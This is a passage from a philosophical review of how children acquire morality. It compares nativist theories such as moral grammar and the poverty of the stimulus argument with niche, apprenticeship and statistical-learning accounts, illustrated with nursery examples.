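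If moral grammar is correct, children everywhere should judge Ned more harshly than Oscar as soon as they can follow the two stories, even if their parents have never drawn any such distinction. Responses from English-speaking adults on the internet cannot settle whether they do. Hauser's comparison with language also implies that people who emigrate as adults should find a second morality as hard to acquire as a second language, and should keep traces of their first, while their young children acquire the new one easily. A society in which people consistently approved of Frank and condemned Denise would be very hard to reconcile with the theory.

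Moral foundations theorists should expect some lessons to be easier to teach than others. A nursery that rewarded children for sharing and scolded them for snatching would be working with their innate dispositions, and should get better results than one that put the same effort into teaching the reverse. The theory includes no estimate of how much better. Almost any culture's morality can be made to fit five broad themes with enough reinterpretation, so comparing how fast children learn different lessons is a better test than surveying what adults believe.

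In Stich's simple version, the norm-acquisition model implies no such slope. Children should internalize a rule about shoes as firmly as a rule about hitting if adults enforce both equally, and a child who moves to a new community early enough should acquire its norms rather than those of her birthplace. Children should also fail to acquire norms that adults profess but never enforce. The model would lose support if children objected to hitting before anyone around them had punished it, which is one reason studies of infants matter so much to this debate.

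Niche theorists would expect many of the same things as Sripada and Stich, above all that children take on the norms of the people who raise them, so differences between communities can't decide between the two accounts. A child who has had normal company but has seldom seen anyone enforce a rule would be a more useful case. If she has an inherited acquisition mechanism, she should start looking for norms as soon as she enters a group that has them. If she first had to be shown that there were norms to look for, that would favour the niche account.

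## The niche account: how adults and communities organise moral learning

A niche theorist can agree that morality evolved. In *Moral nativism*, Sterelny (2010) accepts that normative cognition (thinking and acting in terms of norms) develops robustly and is probably an adaptation. Unlike nativists, he attributes this robustness to adults, who scaffold moral development by organising the environment in which the next generation learns. Similarly, nearly every child in Finland learns to read because the country has schools, not because there is a gene for reading.

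### Moral apprentices

Sterelny doubts that inherited modules could hold much of what people need to know about society. In his National Humanities Center essay *The Evolved Apprentice* (2010), which shares its title with his later book, he argues that natural selection can build information into a mind only if the information stays true for a very long time. Sticks and stones still behave as they did in the Pleistocene, but over the last 10,000 years most people gave up foraging, settled down, and came to live in large, unequal groups with formal institutions. A mind stocked with facts about Pleistocene society should cope badly with these changes, yet most people manage well in modern settings such as offices.

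Catherine Driscoll, in a comment beneath the essay, replied that modules need not be so narrow. Stone Age people had no universities, but they had roles, symbols and social norms, and a module abstract enough to handle those might handle a university too. That seems right, but an abstract module gives a child less guidance about what to do in any particular place, so she has more to learn.

Sterelny also doubts that cheats were ever hard to find. "In a village, everyone knows who the bastards are," he writes. By 400,000 years ago people were hunting large animals with short-range weapons, which meant spending days together in danger and discomfort, and such conditions reveal a lot about people. The hard parts were coordinating the hunt and getting someone to confront a dangerous shirker. If he is right, our ancestors had little need for a specialised cheater detector.

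They did need a way to pass on large amounts of local know-how, and Sterelny's model for this is apprenticeship. A carpenter's apprentice does real work from early on, surrounded by tools, half-finished pieces and other people's mistakes. The expert breaks the job into parts, orders them so that each prepares for the next, and chooses good examples. The apprentice still learns by trial and error, but someone has arranged the tasks so that mistakes do little harm. Sterelny thinks norms and values pass between generations in much the same way.

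The staff at Leo's nursery might put out one good truck for three children, so that quarrels over property happen daily, and stay within reach so that nobody gets badly hurt. When Leo snatches the truck, he gets feedback from Sam's crying, the teacher's frown and Mia's shouting. Stories supply cases that the nursery can't. Sterelny stresses that the stories a community tells its children are full of conduct to admire or deplore. A child who has never met a serious liar can still learn about lying from the story of the boy who cried wolf.

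After enough cases, the teacher can put a rule into words, such as "ask before you take", which would mean little to a child who had never had a toy taken. Meanwhile, Leo takes on more responsibility. At three he takes turns while the teacher watches, at five he settles small disputes himself, and at nine he may be refereeing other children's games.

By then he has a large stock of cases to go on. Downes (2013), in *No Magic Bullet Explains the Evolution of Unique Human Traits*, reads Sterelny as holding that moral learning works by matching patterns or prototypes, so that a child judges a new case by its likeness to familiar ones. This would explain how Mia can judge a snatching that nobody has discussed with her, and why she does it so quickly. Speed doesn't prove that a response is inherited. Downes points out that disgust is fast and unreflective, yet what disgusts people varies enormously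 between cultures. He is surprised that Sterelny doesn't use this argument himself.

Any two acts are alike in some respects, though, and Sterelny does not say in advance which respects a child will go by, whereas Mikhail specifies them in his rules. One reader of the essay asked in the comments how anyone could falsify the apprentice model. Downes, who admires the book, suggests that Sterelny work with modellers to make at least one of his feedback loops testable.

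### Where explicit judgement fits

Sterelny also objects that modular nativists have no plausible account of the role of explicit moral judgement. People who study English grammar speak much like everyone else, but people who argue about right and wrong and teach their conclusions to their children sometimes come to feel differently as a result. Someone persuaded by an argument to become vegetarian may find a few years later that the smell of bacon makes her queasy. It is hard to see how an argument could have this effect if unconscious rules produce our moral verdicts.

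A modular theorist has two replies. The first is that reasoning can change how a person describes an action without changing the rules she applies to it. If Mia learns that the teacher had promised Leo the truck, she will see the scene differently and reach a different verdict by the same rules. This reply explains much of everyday moral argument, which is often about facts, but it is less able to explain arguments in which both sides agree about what happened.

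The other reply is that Stich allows a second route to moral judgement, through explicit reasoning. This answers the charge that modular accounts leave reasoning out, but the conclusions people reason their way to must also motivate them. In Sripada and Stich's model, motivation comes from the data base, which fills up with norms that others enforce, and nobody enforces a lone reformer's conclusions. Nothing obvious prevents Sripada and Stich from letting reasoning add norms to the data base directly. But they would then have to allow that conversation shapes what people feel is right, which is most of what Sterelny wanted.

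In *Morality's Dark Past* (2012), Sterelny disagrees with the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who thinks human cooperation began when our ancestors learned to obey commands for fear of punishment. On Kitcher's account, a mother tells her young to share, and the memory of her words later restrains them. Sterelny thinks cooperation grew mostly out of sympathy, trust and the pleasure of doing things together, or, as he puts it, "games rather than canes". He adds that since farming began, explicit norms have served oppression more than social peace.

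This is compatible with his objection, because someone can think moral talk has done harm and still want a theory of the mind to explain it. It does mean that a well-organised niche need not be a good one, since adults can teach deference to a master as carefully as they teach sharing.

### Learning from people and learning about them

A child in a nursery learns a great deal around other people, but not all of it from them. Heyes (2019), in *Is Morality a Gadget?*, divides the information behind a skill into three kinds: nature, which is inherited genetically; nurture, which the learner finds out through her own dealings with the world; and culture, which she inherits socially from people who already have it. Preparing bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, depends on culture. West African children learn from adults how to scrape, grate, wash and boil it, and a child who tried to work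 this out alone would almost certainly die before succeeding.

The last two kinds are easy to tell apart when a child is learning about manioc, but hard when she is learning about people. Heyes compares two social skills. To learn to recognise faces by their overall layout, a child has to see many faces, but the people she sees don't need the skill themselves. She would learn just as well among people whose brain injuries prevented them from recognising anybody. She learns about faces without acquiring the skill from the people around her. To learn to read aloud, she has to hear the right sounds while looking at the right words, and only someone who can already read will supply them, so this skill does pass from one person to another. A useful test is therefore whether the child would have learned as much if the people around her had lacked the ability in question.

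Heyes applies the distinction to an example from the moral foundations theorists. Jesse Graham and colleagues describe Hindu children who grow up bowing to their elders, and take this to show how culture edits an innate first draft of morality. Heyes replies that what the example shows depends on how the children learn to bow, and she imagines three ways.

In one case, a child learns from adults who tell her to bow, perhaps push her gently into position, and explain that bowing shows respect.

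In another case, nobody explains anything to the child. She sees people bowing and guesses that one bows to anyone bigger, then sees a man bow to somebody smaller and has to revise her guess. Eventually she bows to the right people and takes bowing as a sign of respect. This is mostly learning about others, since she could have reached the same result by watching people who bow only because it gets them what they want.

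The remaining case is almost the same, but the child also watches how people react to *her*. She bows to a large playmate. She becomes more confident of her guess if the adults look pleased, and less confident if they look unhappy or turn away. She is now learning from the adults, provided that they react this way because they accept the norm. They need not intend to teach her. Heyes writes that norms can "leak" out of the people who hold them.

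Adults pass on much that they would not deliberately teach. A father may tell his daughter that everyone deserves respect but stiffen whenever a beggar comes near, and Heyes's account gives no reason to expect her to learn only what he intended. Researchers who equate culture with instruction will therefore underestimate its role in moral learning. But they will overestimate that role if they call everything children learn about their society "cultural", since even a child with a complete moral grammar would have to learn a lot about the people she applied it to.

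This also matters for evolutionary reasons. Cultural selection can improve only what passes from person to person, as it presumably improved recipes for manioc over generations.

In practice the two kinds of learning are hard to separate, because children may watch, guess, be told and meet disapproval in the same afternoon. Heyes complains that models and laboratory experiments can show how children *could* learn morality, but that finding out how they *do* learn it requires watching them in everyday life. She searched the literature to find out whether morality is a "cognitive gadget", her term for a distinctively human way of thinking that children build through social interaction, but reports, "So far, I have failed." She blames this partly on a bias towards nativism in the field, and gives the reception of certain infant studies as an example.

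### A gadget for norms

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2022) proposes that other people supply much of the machinery children use to acquire norms, whereas Sripada and Stich propose that children inherit it.

She begins by observing that people comply with norms, enforce them, and comment on them, saying what is allowed or wrong. She argues that young children comply with norms and enforce them through fast, automatic processes that also serve many other purposes and that many animals share. As an example, she imagines how a Victorian child learned to stand when an adult came into the room. At first he did it for the smiles. With repetition it became a habit, and the feeling of getting up became pleasant in itself because it had so often come just before a smile. Conditioning alone had given him an intrinsic motive for obeying the norm.

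Enforcement can start just as simply. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar and to find surprises unpleasant, so a child may, without meaning to reward anyone, be friendlier to people who behave in the usual way. In experiments, children who have seen an adult put an object in a certain place protest when a puppet moves it somewhere else, saying things like "Must go in there!" Heyes thinks the children are reacting to an unpleasant surprise and to the loss of a reward they had come to expect.

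The deliberate part comes later. Through years of conversation about what people may and may not do, children build a new way of thinking from two older abilities, reasoning and working out what others have in mind. They learn to see norms as a special kind of regularity, and to feel guilt, shame and indignation about them. In Heyes's view, this way of thinking gains influence in middle childhood and is not complete until adulthood.

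Her best evidence is that people mix up what is common with what is right. In one study, children aged four to thirteen were told that members of a group usually listen to one kind of music. They disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and some said it wasn't allowed. In another study, adults learned about a fictional hunting tool called a "stagnar". Their idea of a normal stagnar depended on both the lengths they had seen and the lengths they had heard worked well. If a dedicated mechanism learned norms only from what people approve and punish, how common something is should not affect what it learns.

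This counts more against a mechanism sealed off from other information than against one that can use it. Most people obey most norms most of the time, so common behaviour is a fair guide to what is required. A mechanism that evolved to learn norms quickly might well use that guide.

Heyes also questions the evidence that people are specially built to punish. In economic games, players will pay to punish a stranger who has cheated someone else. Western adults seldom do this outside such games and when nobody is watching, which suggests that the players are partly trying to impress the experimenter. She accepts that people find punishing satisfying, but so, it seems, do some other animals, since laboratory mice and hamsters will work for the chance to fight.

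Mia's reaction is harder for Heyes to explain. Snatching must be one of the most familiar sights in any nursery, so if children simply disliked the unfamiliar, Mia should have got used to it. Heyes can reply that rewards and associations also affect how children react. Perhaps Sam's crying upsets Mia because she has cried herself, and perhaps adults have smiled at her for objecting before. Observers could check the second possibility by recording what adults do when a toddler first objects to a theft. If children regularly object before anybody has encouraged it, Heyes would have to rely on the first explanation, that Mia objects because Sam's crying upsets her.

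If her account is right, parents and teachers give children rules and also build their ability to understand and use them. A generation that stopped talking about right and wrong might therefore leave its children less able to think in those terms. Sripada and Stich would predict only that the children would acquire different or fewer norms.

### Shaping minds and holding people to account

In his 2013 book *Mindshaping*, the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki extends this kind of thinking to social understanding generally. He argues that people are easy to read because others have shaped them to be, whereas psychologists have long held that people cooperate so well because they are good at reading each other's minds. Through imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms, members of a community come to think and act alike, which makes them much easier to predict. A driver can trust oncoming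 traffic to stay on its own side without knowing what the other drivers believe, because they have all had the same training.

Adults' expectations can also shape a child. Parents who hear a baby's cry as anger will treat her differently from parents who hear it as fear, and over the years this treatment may help to make their interpretation true. The philosopher Victoria McGeer makes a similar point about responsibility. She builds on Peter Strawson's observation that we respond to each other's conduct with attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, that we usually reserve for people. When we resent what someone did, we treat them as able to see why it was wrong, and McGeer argues that this treatment helps them develop that ability.

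Suppose the teacher tells Leo, "You know better than that." He may not yet, but she has addressed him as somebody who can see the point and answer for himself, and he now has to respond. He may offer an excuse, which the teacher accepts or doesn't, or he may say sorry and return the truck. Each time he responds, he practises the skill she credited him with a little too early. McGeer thinks adults still need this support, because people stay responsive to moral reasons partly through others continuing to expect it of them.

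One worry is that this makes it fair to blame people for failing to do what they can't do. McGeer can reply that the blame is aimed at what the person could become, but that does little for someone who never develops the ability. Holding someone responsible can also only work as scaffolding if the ability is nearly within reach, which is why reproaching a cat doesn't make it a responsible agent. The reproach must also leave room for a reply, because a child who hears only that he is a bad boy has nothing to practise. McGeer's case is mainly philosophical and doesn't establish how large the effect is.

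### Two developmental niches

Super and Harkness's developmental niche is a tool for describing any childhood by its settings, customs and caretakers' beliefs. In Kenya, Super found that Kipsigis babies sat and walked earlier than American babies but had no such lead in crawling. Their families deliberately trained them to sit and walk. Applied to morality, the niche account would lead us to ask what a community practises with its children, and to expect them to learn those things early, but not everything.

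The psychologist Darcia Narvaez uses the term "evolved developmental niche" for the care that she thinks children received in small foraging bands for most of human history. It includes years of breastfeeding, almost constant touch, quick responses to distress, several devoted caregivers and plenty of free play. She argues that children who miss out on much of this care tend to become self-protective and find it harder to be open and generous with others.

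Super and Harkness describe niches without ranking them, while Narvaez says which one children need. She focuses mostly on how early care shapes a child's emotions, while Sterelny focuses more on how older children acquire norms and skills. Narvaez's claim is bolder and harder to establish, because parents who respond quickly to a crying baby also differ from other parents in income, temperament and genes. Any of these might explain why their children turn out kinder.

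### Who built the first niche?

If children need competent adults to organise their moral learning, how did the first adults become competent? In the National Humanities Center essay, Sterelny draws on the biologist Eva Jablonka's idea that skills can pass between generations as a side effect of what adults are doing anyway. Adults who make stone tools leave flakes, cores and failed attempts lying about, and their young play with them. This requires no teaching and no special ability to learn from others. Once useful skills spread in this way, better learners have an advantage, and so do the children of adults who make learning easier. Natural selection and habit can then gradually improve both children's learning and adults' support for it.

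This account is more convincing for tools than for morals. A child can learn something about how a handaxe was made from a broken one, but a quarrel that ended peacefully leaves no physical trace to learn from. Sterelny partly fills the gap by suggesting that some of the groundwork wasn't moral at all. Making a handaxe takes time and concentration, and the maker has to start well before he needs it. Toolmaking may therefore have selected for self-control, which then allowed people to share food without snatching and fighting. Heyes's leaks would also help explain the first niche. Adults who lost patience with a greedy youngster and pushed him away could have taught him something before anyone had a norm about greed. But their irritation would have left no fossil evidence, and this explanation remains a sketch of what could have happened.

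### Bad nurseries

Many children grow up with cruel, absent or inattentive adults, and most of them still learn that it is wrong to hit people. Judith Smetana and colleagues reported in 1984 that abused and neglected preschoolers, like other children, judged moral offences to be more serious than breaches of convention and less dependent on rules. If adults organise moral learning, the niche account needs to explain why these children learn this even when the adults around them organise it badly.

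One answer is that parents are only part of the niche. A neglected child may still learn norms from siblings, neighbours, a teacher, other children and stories on television. With so many sources, moral learning can continue when one or two are lost, though a child who has lost nearly all of them is worse off.

Heyes's distinction suggests another answer. Some moral knowledge hardly requires a competent teacher. A child who has been hit knows that it hurts, and when she hits somebody else she can see him cry. She learns this *about* people, and could learn it even if everyone around her behaved badly. It would therefore be unsurprising if judgements about plain physical harm survived almost any upbringing.

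Nativists can explain the same result by saying that the judgement was there all along, so robustness alone does not favour either side. The accounts do make different predictions about what neglect will damage. On the niche account, neglected children should do well at judging hitting but worse at whatever takes practice with skilled partners, such as giving reasons, making amends or weighing one person's claim against another's. A moral grammarian should expect no such gap, even on the Ned and Oscar cases.

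### A prepared learner

A niche cannot turn just any animal into a moral agent, so every niche theorist must assume that the learner brings something to it. The dispute is over how much. Heyes thinks that genetic evolution has given children a "starter kit" of small adjustments to ordinary abilities. They have more capacity to learn and remember than other apes, they attend more to faces and voices, and they care more about social rewards. These adjustments help children learn anything from other people, whether or not it concerns morality.

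Sterelny's learner is better equipped. He stresses that children delight in joint activity, and cites work by Felix Warneken in which young chimpanzees collaborated to get something they wanted but lost interest once they had it, while children carried on. Paul Sheldon Davies, another commenter on his essay, calls us "affective apprentices" and adds the emotional systems that people share with other mammals, such as the distress of separation, which makes a young animal seek company and pay close attention to others.

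Experience can redirect such sympathetic reactions. Heyes cites a 1982 experiment in which people playing a game saw smiling while they themselves grimaced, or the reverse, on just 16 occasions. Afterwards they were more likely than others to grimace at a smile. The change was quick, but the experiment does not show where the reactions came from.

Niche construction doesn't by itself favour learning over inheritance. In *La evolución de la moralidad a través de la construcción de nichos*, Corrales Pavía (2024) gives the example of herders who changed their surroundings by keeping dairy animals, which over many generations favoured genes for digesting milk in adulthood. He argues that morality evolved similarly, with people's rules for each other favouring those who had an inner moral sense. Many nativists already think that living under norms selected for minds that are good at acquiring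 them. By contrast, *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, defends the view that moral cognition is a "learned adaptation", useful and shaped by evolution but passed on by learning.

Sterelny's argument about stability can help to decide how much a child might inherit. Selection can build in only what stays true, and he is right that forms of property, rank and government have changed. His argument therefore counts against an innate theory of ownership or authority. It counts much less against an innate readiness to look for norms, since finding out what the norms are has been useful for as long as norms have existed. It also counts much less against the innate ban on battery that Mikhail proposes, since being hit has been harmful for much longer than that. To argue against these two, niche theorists have to show that children could learn the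 same things from the experience they actually get.

### A learner's place in the niche

Between them, these authors describe what a learner's position in a moral community involves, although none of them gives the full list.

1. **Long exposure.** This comes from Sterelny, whose apprentices spend years among people who are already competent. Narvaez adds that the earliest years matter most.
2. **Feedback driven by norms.** This is Heyes's condition. Other people's pleasure or displeasure must come from norms that they accept themselves, whether or not they mean to teach.
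3. **Graded participation.** This is Sterelny's too. The learner does real things with real consequences from the start, and others give her harder ones as she improves.
4. **Being held responsible.** This comes from McGeer. Others treat the learner as able to answer for what she does, slightly before she fully can, and they listen to the answer.
5. **A stake in the outcome.** None of these authors makes this a separate condition, but Sterelny comes closest. His foragers depended on one another for food and safety, so each had something to lose if cooperation failed. Leo has a stake in the rule against snatching because he has toys of his own, and because he wants Sam to go on playing with him.

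## Is a child's experience rich enough to learn morality from?

Mia objects when Leo snatches Sam's truck, although nobody has given her a theory of ownership or a definition of harm. Moral nativists argue that children like her know more about right and wrong than they could have learned by that age, so they must have inherited some of that knowledge. Chomsky made the same kind of argument about grammar, and philosophers call it the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Mikhail's *Universal moral grammar* presents it as one of two fundamental arguments for moral grammar, the one that has to show that the unconscious rules are innate.

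### The argument in steps

Susan Dwyer starts with the instructions parents give their children, which don't help much. Specific ones, such as not to hit Mary just because she took your ice cream, don't cover the next quarrel. General ones, such as not to hurt people, seem to rule out dentistry, since it can hurt. Yet Dwyer argues that at two or three, children begin to treat moral rules differently from conventions, such as what to wear to nursery, although parents punish breaches of both and never explain the difference. Children also seem to end up with the same distinction even though parents raise them in very different ways.

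Mikhail (2008) argues in *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* that even young children's moral competence resembles a legal code, with theories of crime, tort, contract and agency. He was replying to Chandra Sripada, who had criticised moral nativism on the assumption that children learn simple commands like "share your toys". In Mikhail's view, neither explicit instruction nor any known process of imitation or socialisation explains how children acquire this competence, so he sees "grounds for concluding it may be innate".

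Put together, their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Children nearly everywhere come to draw complex moral distinctions, some of them by the age of three.
2. A child with only general-purpose learning abilities could not acquire these distinctions without certain evidence, such as an explanation of the principle or examples that rule out the alternatives.
3. Children's experience does not contain enough of this evidence, or at least not every child's does.
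4. What children know but could not have learned, they must have inherited.
5. Therefore children inherit principles or learning mechanisms that are specific to morality.

Dwyer accepts that children's surroundings contain morally relevant information, but asks whether there is enough of it and whether every child gets it. The "poverty" of a child's experience is relative to what the child has to learn. A child could have plenty of moral experience and still not have enough to learn the principle of double effect from it.

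The child's age matters too. In *Is Morality Innate?*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz says a nativist has to show that children have a rule at a certain age and have not yet encountered enough data to choose it over its many rivals. Most of the trolley evidence comes from adults, who have had decades of news, films and arguments about blame. For double effect to support the nativist argument, young children would have to apply it as well.

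Even linguists have found it hard to show that children know more than they could have learned from experience. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz wrote in 2002 that the argument still lacked a single good example for language after some forty years of work, even though researchers can record nearly everything a child hears.

### How much does the child know?

Sripada was in effect criticizing the first premise, that children's moral knowledge is complex. If Mia knows only a handful of simple rules, a nativist has little to explain. Mikhail is right that she knows more than that, since she can judge a case that nobody has discussed with her. But "a theory of contract" overstates what a three-year-old knows. Children come to understand who owns stolen, given and lost things at different ages, so they could be learning the rules of ownership one at a time.

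Prinz considers whether children generalise further than their experience allows. A child may learn from experience not to bully people, but she can't learn in the same way not to commit axe murder or embezzlement. Prinz thinks instruction can explain this, because adults tell children not to harm others, and that general instruction covers axe murder. Where no general instruction is available, as with rules about rank or sex, he predicts that children will be bad at guessing what adults think. He knows of no case in which children draw the right moral conclusion from too little instruction, and says nativists need to find one.

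Double effect looks like a better candidate than the wrongness of embezzlement for something children can't learn from experience. "Don't harm others" is too broad, since it would also forbid Denise to turn the train. A child who follows that rule has to learn its exceptions, which adults don't usually explain. But adults do sometimes demonstrate them, as when nobody tells off a nurse for giving a painful injection.

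### What parents and others supply

Sterelny, Prinz and the philosopher Carsten Fogh Nielsen all deny the premise that children's experience lacks the necessary evidence. In *It's Complicated*, Nielsen (2013) complains that nativists count little except parents' explicit instructions as evidence, and underestimate even those. He cites an estimate by the psychologist Martin Hoffman that every six to nine minutes, parents press children aged two to ten to change their behaviour. That comes to about 50 times a day and over 15,000 times a year.

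Many of those 15,000 episodes are presumably about putting on coats, brushing teeth and going to bed, and a child who heard only "stop it" would not learn much from hearing it more often. Hoffman's work on what parents say is more useful than the number of episodes. Parents often point out that another person is upset and that the child caused it, which Hoffman calls induction. When the teacher asks Leo to look at Sam's face, she gives him a reason that he can use again with a different toy and a different victim.

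Prinz answers Dwyer more directly, arguing that parents respond differently to moral offences and to breaches of convention, so children can learn the distinction by copying how adults reason about each. According to the research he cites, parents tend to meet moral offences with assertions of power and appeals to rights, and breaches of convention with reasoning and appeals to social order. Researchers have found similar differences in Japan and India. Other children also respond differently, laughing at a boy who wears pyjamas to school but treating a boy who starts fights more harshly. Prinz also describes a party with four children of about eighteen months, where the parents reacted angrily when a child hurt another but never when one broke a rule of etiquette.

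The party example proves little, and Prinz would probably agree. He cites observational studies of parents of three-year-olds, but Dwyer says children that age already draw the distinction, so Prinz has to assume that parents treat younger children the same way.

His sources and Nielsen's disagree about what parents do. Hoffman holds that pointing out distress works best for teaching rules about physical harm, and that parents need other methods, such as asserting power or threatening to withdraw affection, to teach rules of etiquette. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern Prinz describes. An attentive child could learn from either pattern. But if families differ in which one they follow, children have to reach the same distinction from opposite cues, and Dwyer asked whether the evidence is available to *every* child.

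Sterelny argues that children learn morality by taking part in their community, as well as from the stories and chances for safe mistakes that adults provide. As Nielsen reports, he objects that nativists picture the child as a traveller working out the customs of a strange country, when a child like Mia is trying to join her community rather than describe it. She quarrels, makes up, tries things and gets them wrong, and each attempt produces evidence that an observer would never see. Sterelny also denies that whatever children know without being taught must come from inherited moral principles. He attributes it to ordinary psychological mechanisms and well-organised surroundings.

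Nielsen draws on Hegel to identify a further gap in the nativist argument. Hegel held that belonging to a family and earning a living among others gradually change what a person wants. People in a family come to include each other's happiness in their own, and people in a market can satisfy their own needs only by attending to the needs of others. Nielsen admits that this is speculative. Still, the nativist argument concerns only judgement, while moral competence also includes motivation, and nobody has shown that experience is too poor to teach that.

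None of this refutes nativism, as Nielsen says, because nativists have other arguments. Nor does it fully refute this one. Sterelny and Nielsen show that children have a great deal of moral experience, but a child could hear many stories about kindness without hearing one that distinguishes Ned, who uses a man's body to slow a train, from Oscar, who doesn't.

The most direct test would be to raise a child without any moral guidance, which would be unethical. Prinz discusses the closest case, a boy of about twelve who came out of a forest in southern France in 1799 after apparently growing up there alone. The physician Jean Itard took charge of him and named him Victor. After one lesson in which Victor had worked well and expected praise, Itard threw Victor's books around the room and dragged him towards the closet once used to punish him. Victor had always accepted punishment he had earned,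 but this time he fought and finally bit Itard's hand. Itard took this as "incontestable proof" that Victor had a feeling for justice.

Prinz is unconvinced, because Itard had already spent a long time punishing Victor for stealing, so the boy had received some moral education. Victor was also prone to tantrums, and even rats can react violently when they expect a reward and are suddenly punished instead.

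### Learning from a few examples

Unlike critics who say that children's experience is rich, the philosopher Shaun Nichols is prepared to assume that children's evidence is "scant and equivocal". He denies the premise that a general-purpose learner would need more. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue that children could infer moral rules from a few examples by sound statistical reasoning.

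They want to explain why people understand most rules as act-based. An act-based rule forbids producing a certain outcome on purpose, but not merely allowing it. An outcome-based rule forbids both. Suppose Mia's teacher tells off a child for putting a toy on the stairs. The scolding fits the rule "don't put toys on the stairs", but it also fits "don't let there be toys on the stairs", which Mia breaks whenever she walks past a toy truck on the stairs and leaves it there. A utilitarian, who cares only about results, would prefer the second rule, but most people assume the first.

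Nichols and colleagues explain this by the size principle, which Nichols (2015), in an earlier talk with the same title, traces to research on word learning by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum. If someone uses a new word for three Dalmatians in a row, it probably means "Dalmatian" and not "dog", because if it meant "dog" a poodle should have turned up by now. In general, when two hypotheses both fit the examples, the narrower one makes those particular examples more likely:

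P(examples | rule) = (1/size of rule)^n

Here *n* is the number of examples, and the size of a rule is the number of kinds of act that would break it. The same reasoning applies to dice. A friend has a four-sided die and a twelve-sided one, secretly picks one, and rolls 2, 4 and 1. Both dice could produce those numbers, but the four-sided one is the better guess.

Suppose the narrow rule about the stairs covers 4 ways of putting a toy there, and the wide rule covers those 4 plus 8 ways of leaving one there. Mia sees three scoldings, each for putting a toy there. The probability of those three examples is (1/4)^3, or 1 in 64, if the narrow rule is the real one, and (1/12)^3, or 1 in 1,728, if the wide rule is. The examples are therefore 27 times as likely under the narrow rule.

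Mia should combine this with what she thought beforehand. Suppose she first thought the wide rule three times as likely as the narrow one, so the odds on the narrow rule were 1 to 3. After one example the odds are even, after two they are 3 to 1, and after three, 9 to 1. She is now 90% confident of the narrow rule, although nobody has told her that she may leave a toy on the stairs, and nothing she saw contradicts the wide rule. The size principle shows that a child can learn a rule even when, as nativists often point out, her experience doesn't exclude the alternatives.

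In the 2016 experiments, participants saw sample violations of an unfamiliar rule and had to work out what it prohibited. Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that just one violation, in which someone intentionally caused the outcome, was enough for participants to infer that the rule was act-based.

That is faster than the size principle can easily explain. With the sizes above, one example multiplies the odds by only 3, so anybody who draws a firm conclusion from it must have favoured act-based rules already. Ayars and Nichols acknowledge that this preference might be innate, but they suggest that people have instead learned an "overhypothesis", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term for a generalisation about what sort of generalisation to expect. If each bag of marbles you have opened held only one colour, then after drawing one red marble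 from a new bag you will expect the rest to be red. Most rules that people learn are act-based, so they come to expect the next one to be act-based too. Someone who starts at 9 to 1 for that reason will reach 27 to 1 after one example.

The finding about single violations fits both explanations, because anyone old enough to take part in such an experiment has already learned many rules. The explanations make different predictions about someone who grows up with mostly outcome-based rules. If Ayars and Nichols are right, she should expect the next rule to be outcome-based too, whereas an innate bias should still incline her against expecting that.

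Nichols has extended the approach to other features of morality. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir use it to explain how people acquire parochial rules, which bind only the members of a group. If everyone who gets into trouble for an act belongs to your own group, the evidence favors the narrower rule "*we* mustn't do this" over "nobody may do this", so the explanation doesn't require a deep-rooted tribal bias. Nichols's *Rational rules* also gives a statistical account of how people come to believe a principle of liberty, a kind of principle that Mikhail includes in his moral grammar.

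### Which rules does the child consider?

A learner of this kind can only choose among rules she has already thought of. The formula specifies how Mia should divide her confidence between "don't put" and "don't let there be", but it doesn't explain how she came to consider those two rules. She has to understand that a scolding means somebody broke a rule, and to distinguish causing something from allowing it.

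Mia also has to ignore a vast number of silly alternatives. Suppose all three scoldings involved Leo and a red truck. The rule "Leo mustn't put red trucks on the stairs" covers only one kind of act, so the formula gives those examples a probability of 1, which is 64 times their probability under the sensible narrow rule. Mia can reject the silly rule only if she thought it very improbable to begin with, and the formula provides no reason why she should.

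A nativist could say that Nichols has only moved the innate morality from the rules to the list of candidate rules. That would be a fair objection if the candidates used specifically moral ideas. But Mia needs to distinguish causing from allowing, and doing something on purpose from doing it by accident, even to understand spilt milk, so these distinctions may be innate without being moral. She could also have learned that rules about one boy and one colour of truck are rare. The objection is stronger against any attempt to explain Mikhail's whole system this way, because a child with no notion of consent can't consider a rule about contact without consent, however many examples she sees.

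The calculation also assumes that the examples are a fair sample of everything the rule forbids. Teachers notice a child who puts a truck on the stairs more readily than one who walks past it. If the teacher would scold only the first child under either rule, because she never sees the second, Mia can learn nothing about the rule from the absence of scoldings for walking past. Teachers are also inconsistent. A single scolding for walking past would reduce the probability of the narrow rule to zero, unless Mia allowed for the teacher making mistakes. A real child presumably does something rougher than this calculation, and Nichols's case depends on how closely she approximates it.

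### Working it out and answering back

Nichols's learner tries to identify the rules other people follow, while constructivists think children also judge whether those rules are good. The modern version of the constructivist view goes back to Elliot Turiel, who set out to explain a transition between two of Kohlberg's stages and unexpectedly found that children as young as four could already tell morality from convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* traces contemporary interest in the distinction to experiments he and his collaborators began in the 1970s.

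Dahl and Killen (2018), in *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality in Infancy*, describe such a child as learning by abstracting from what happens between people, interpreting it and evaluating it. Mia has snatched toys and had toys snatched from her, and she has seen who cried each time. From this she can conclude that snatching hurts the child who loses the toy. That conclusion doesn't depend on the teacher forbidding snatching, so if the teacher one day allowed it, Mia would still have grounds to object.

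Dahl and Killen reject the choice between innate and learned, and therefore the premise that whatever children could not have learned must be inherited. Some nativists call a trait innate if it develops without relevant experience. Dahl and Killen reply that almost any interaction with other people, from the first feeding on, is relevant to morality, and that an infant who had none would not develop at all.

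This is a good objection to that definition of "innate", but Dwyer can restate her argument without the definition. A foetus needs food to grow arms, but the food contains no instructions for building them. Moral development could likewise need experience but get its information from somewhere else. To answer her, constructivists have to show that a child's dealings with others are necessary and also contain that information.

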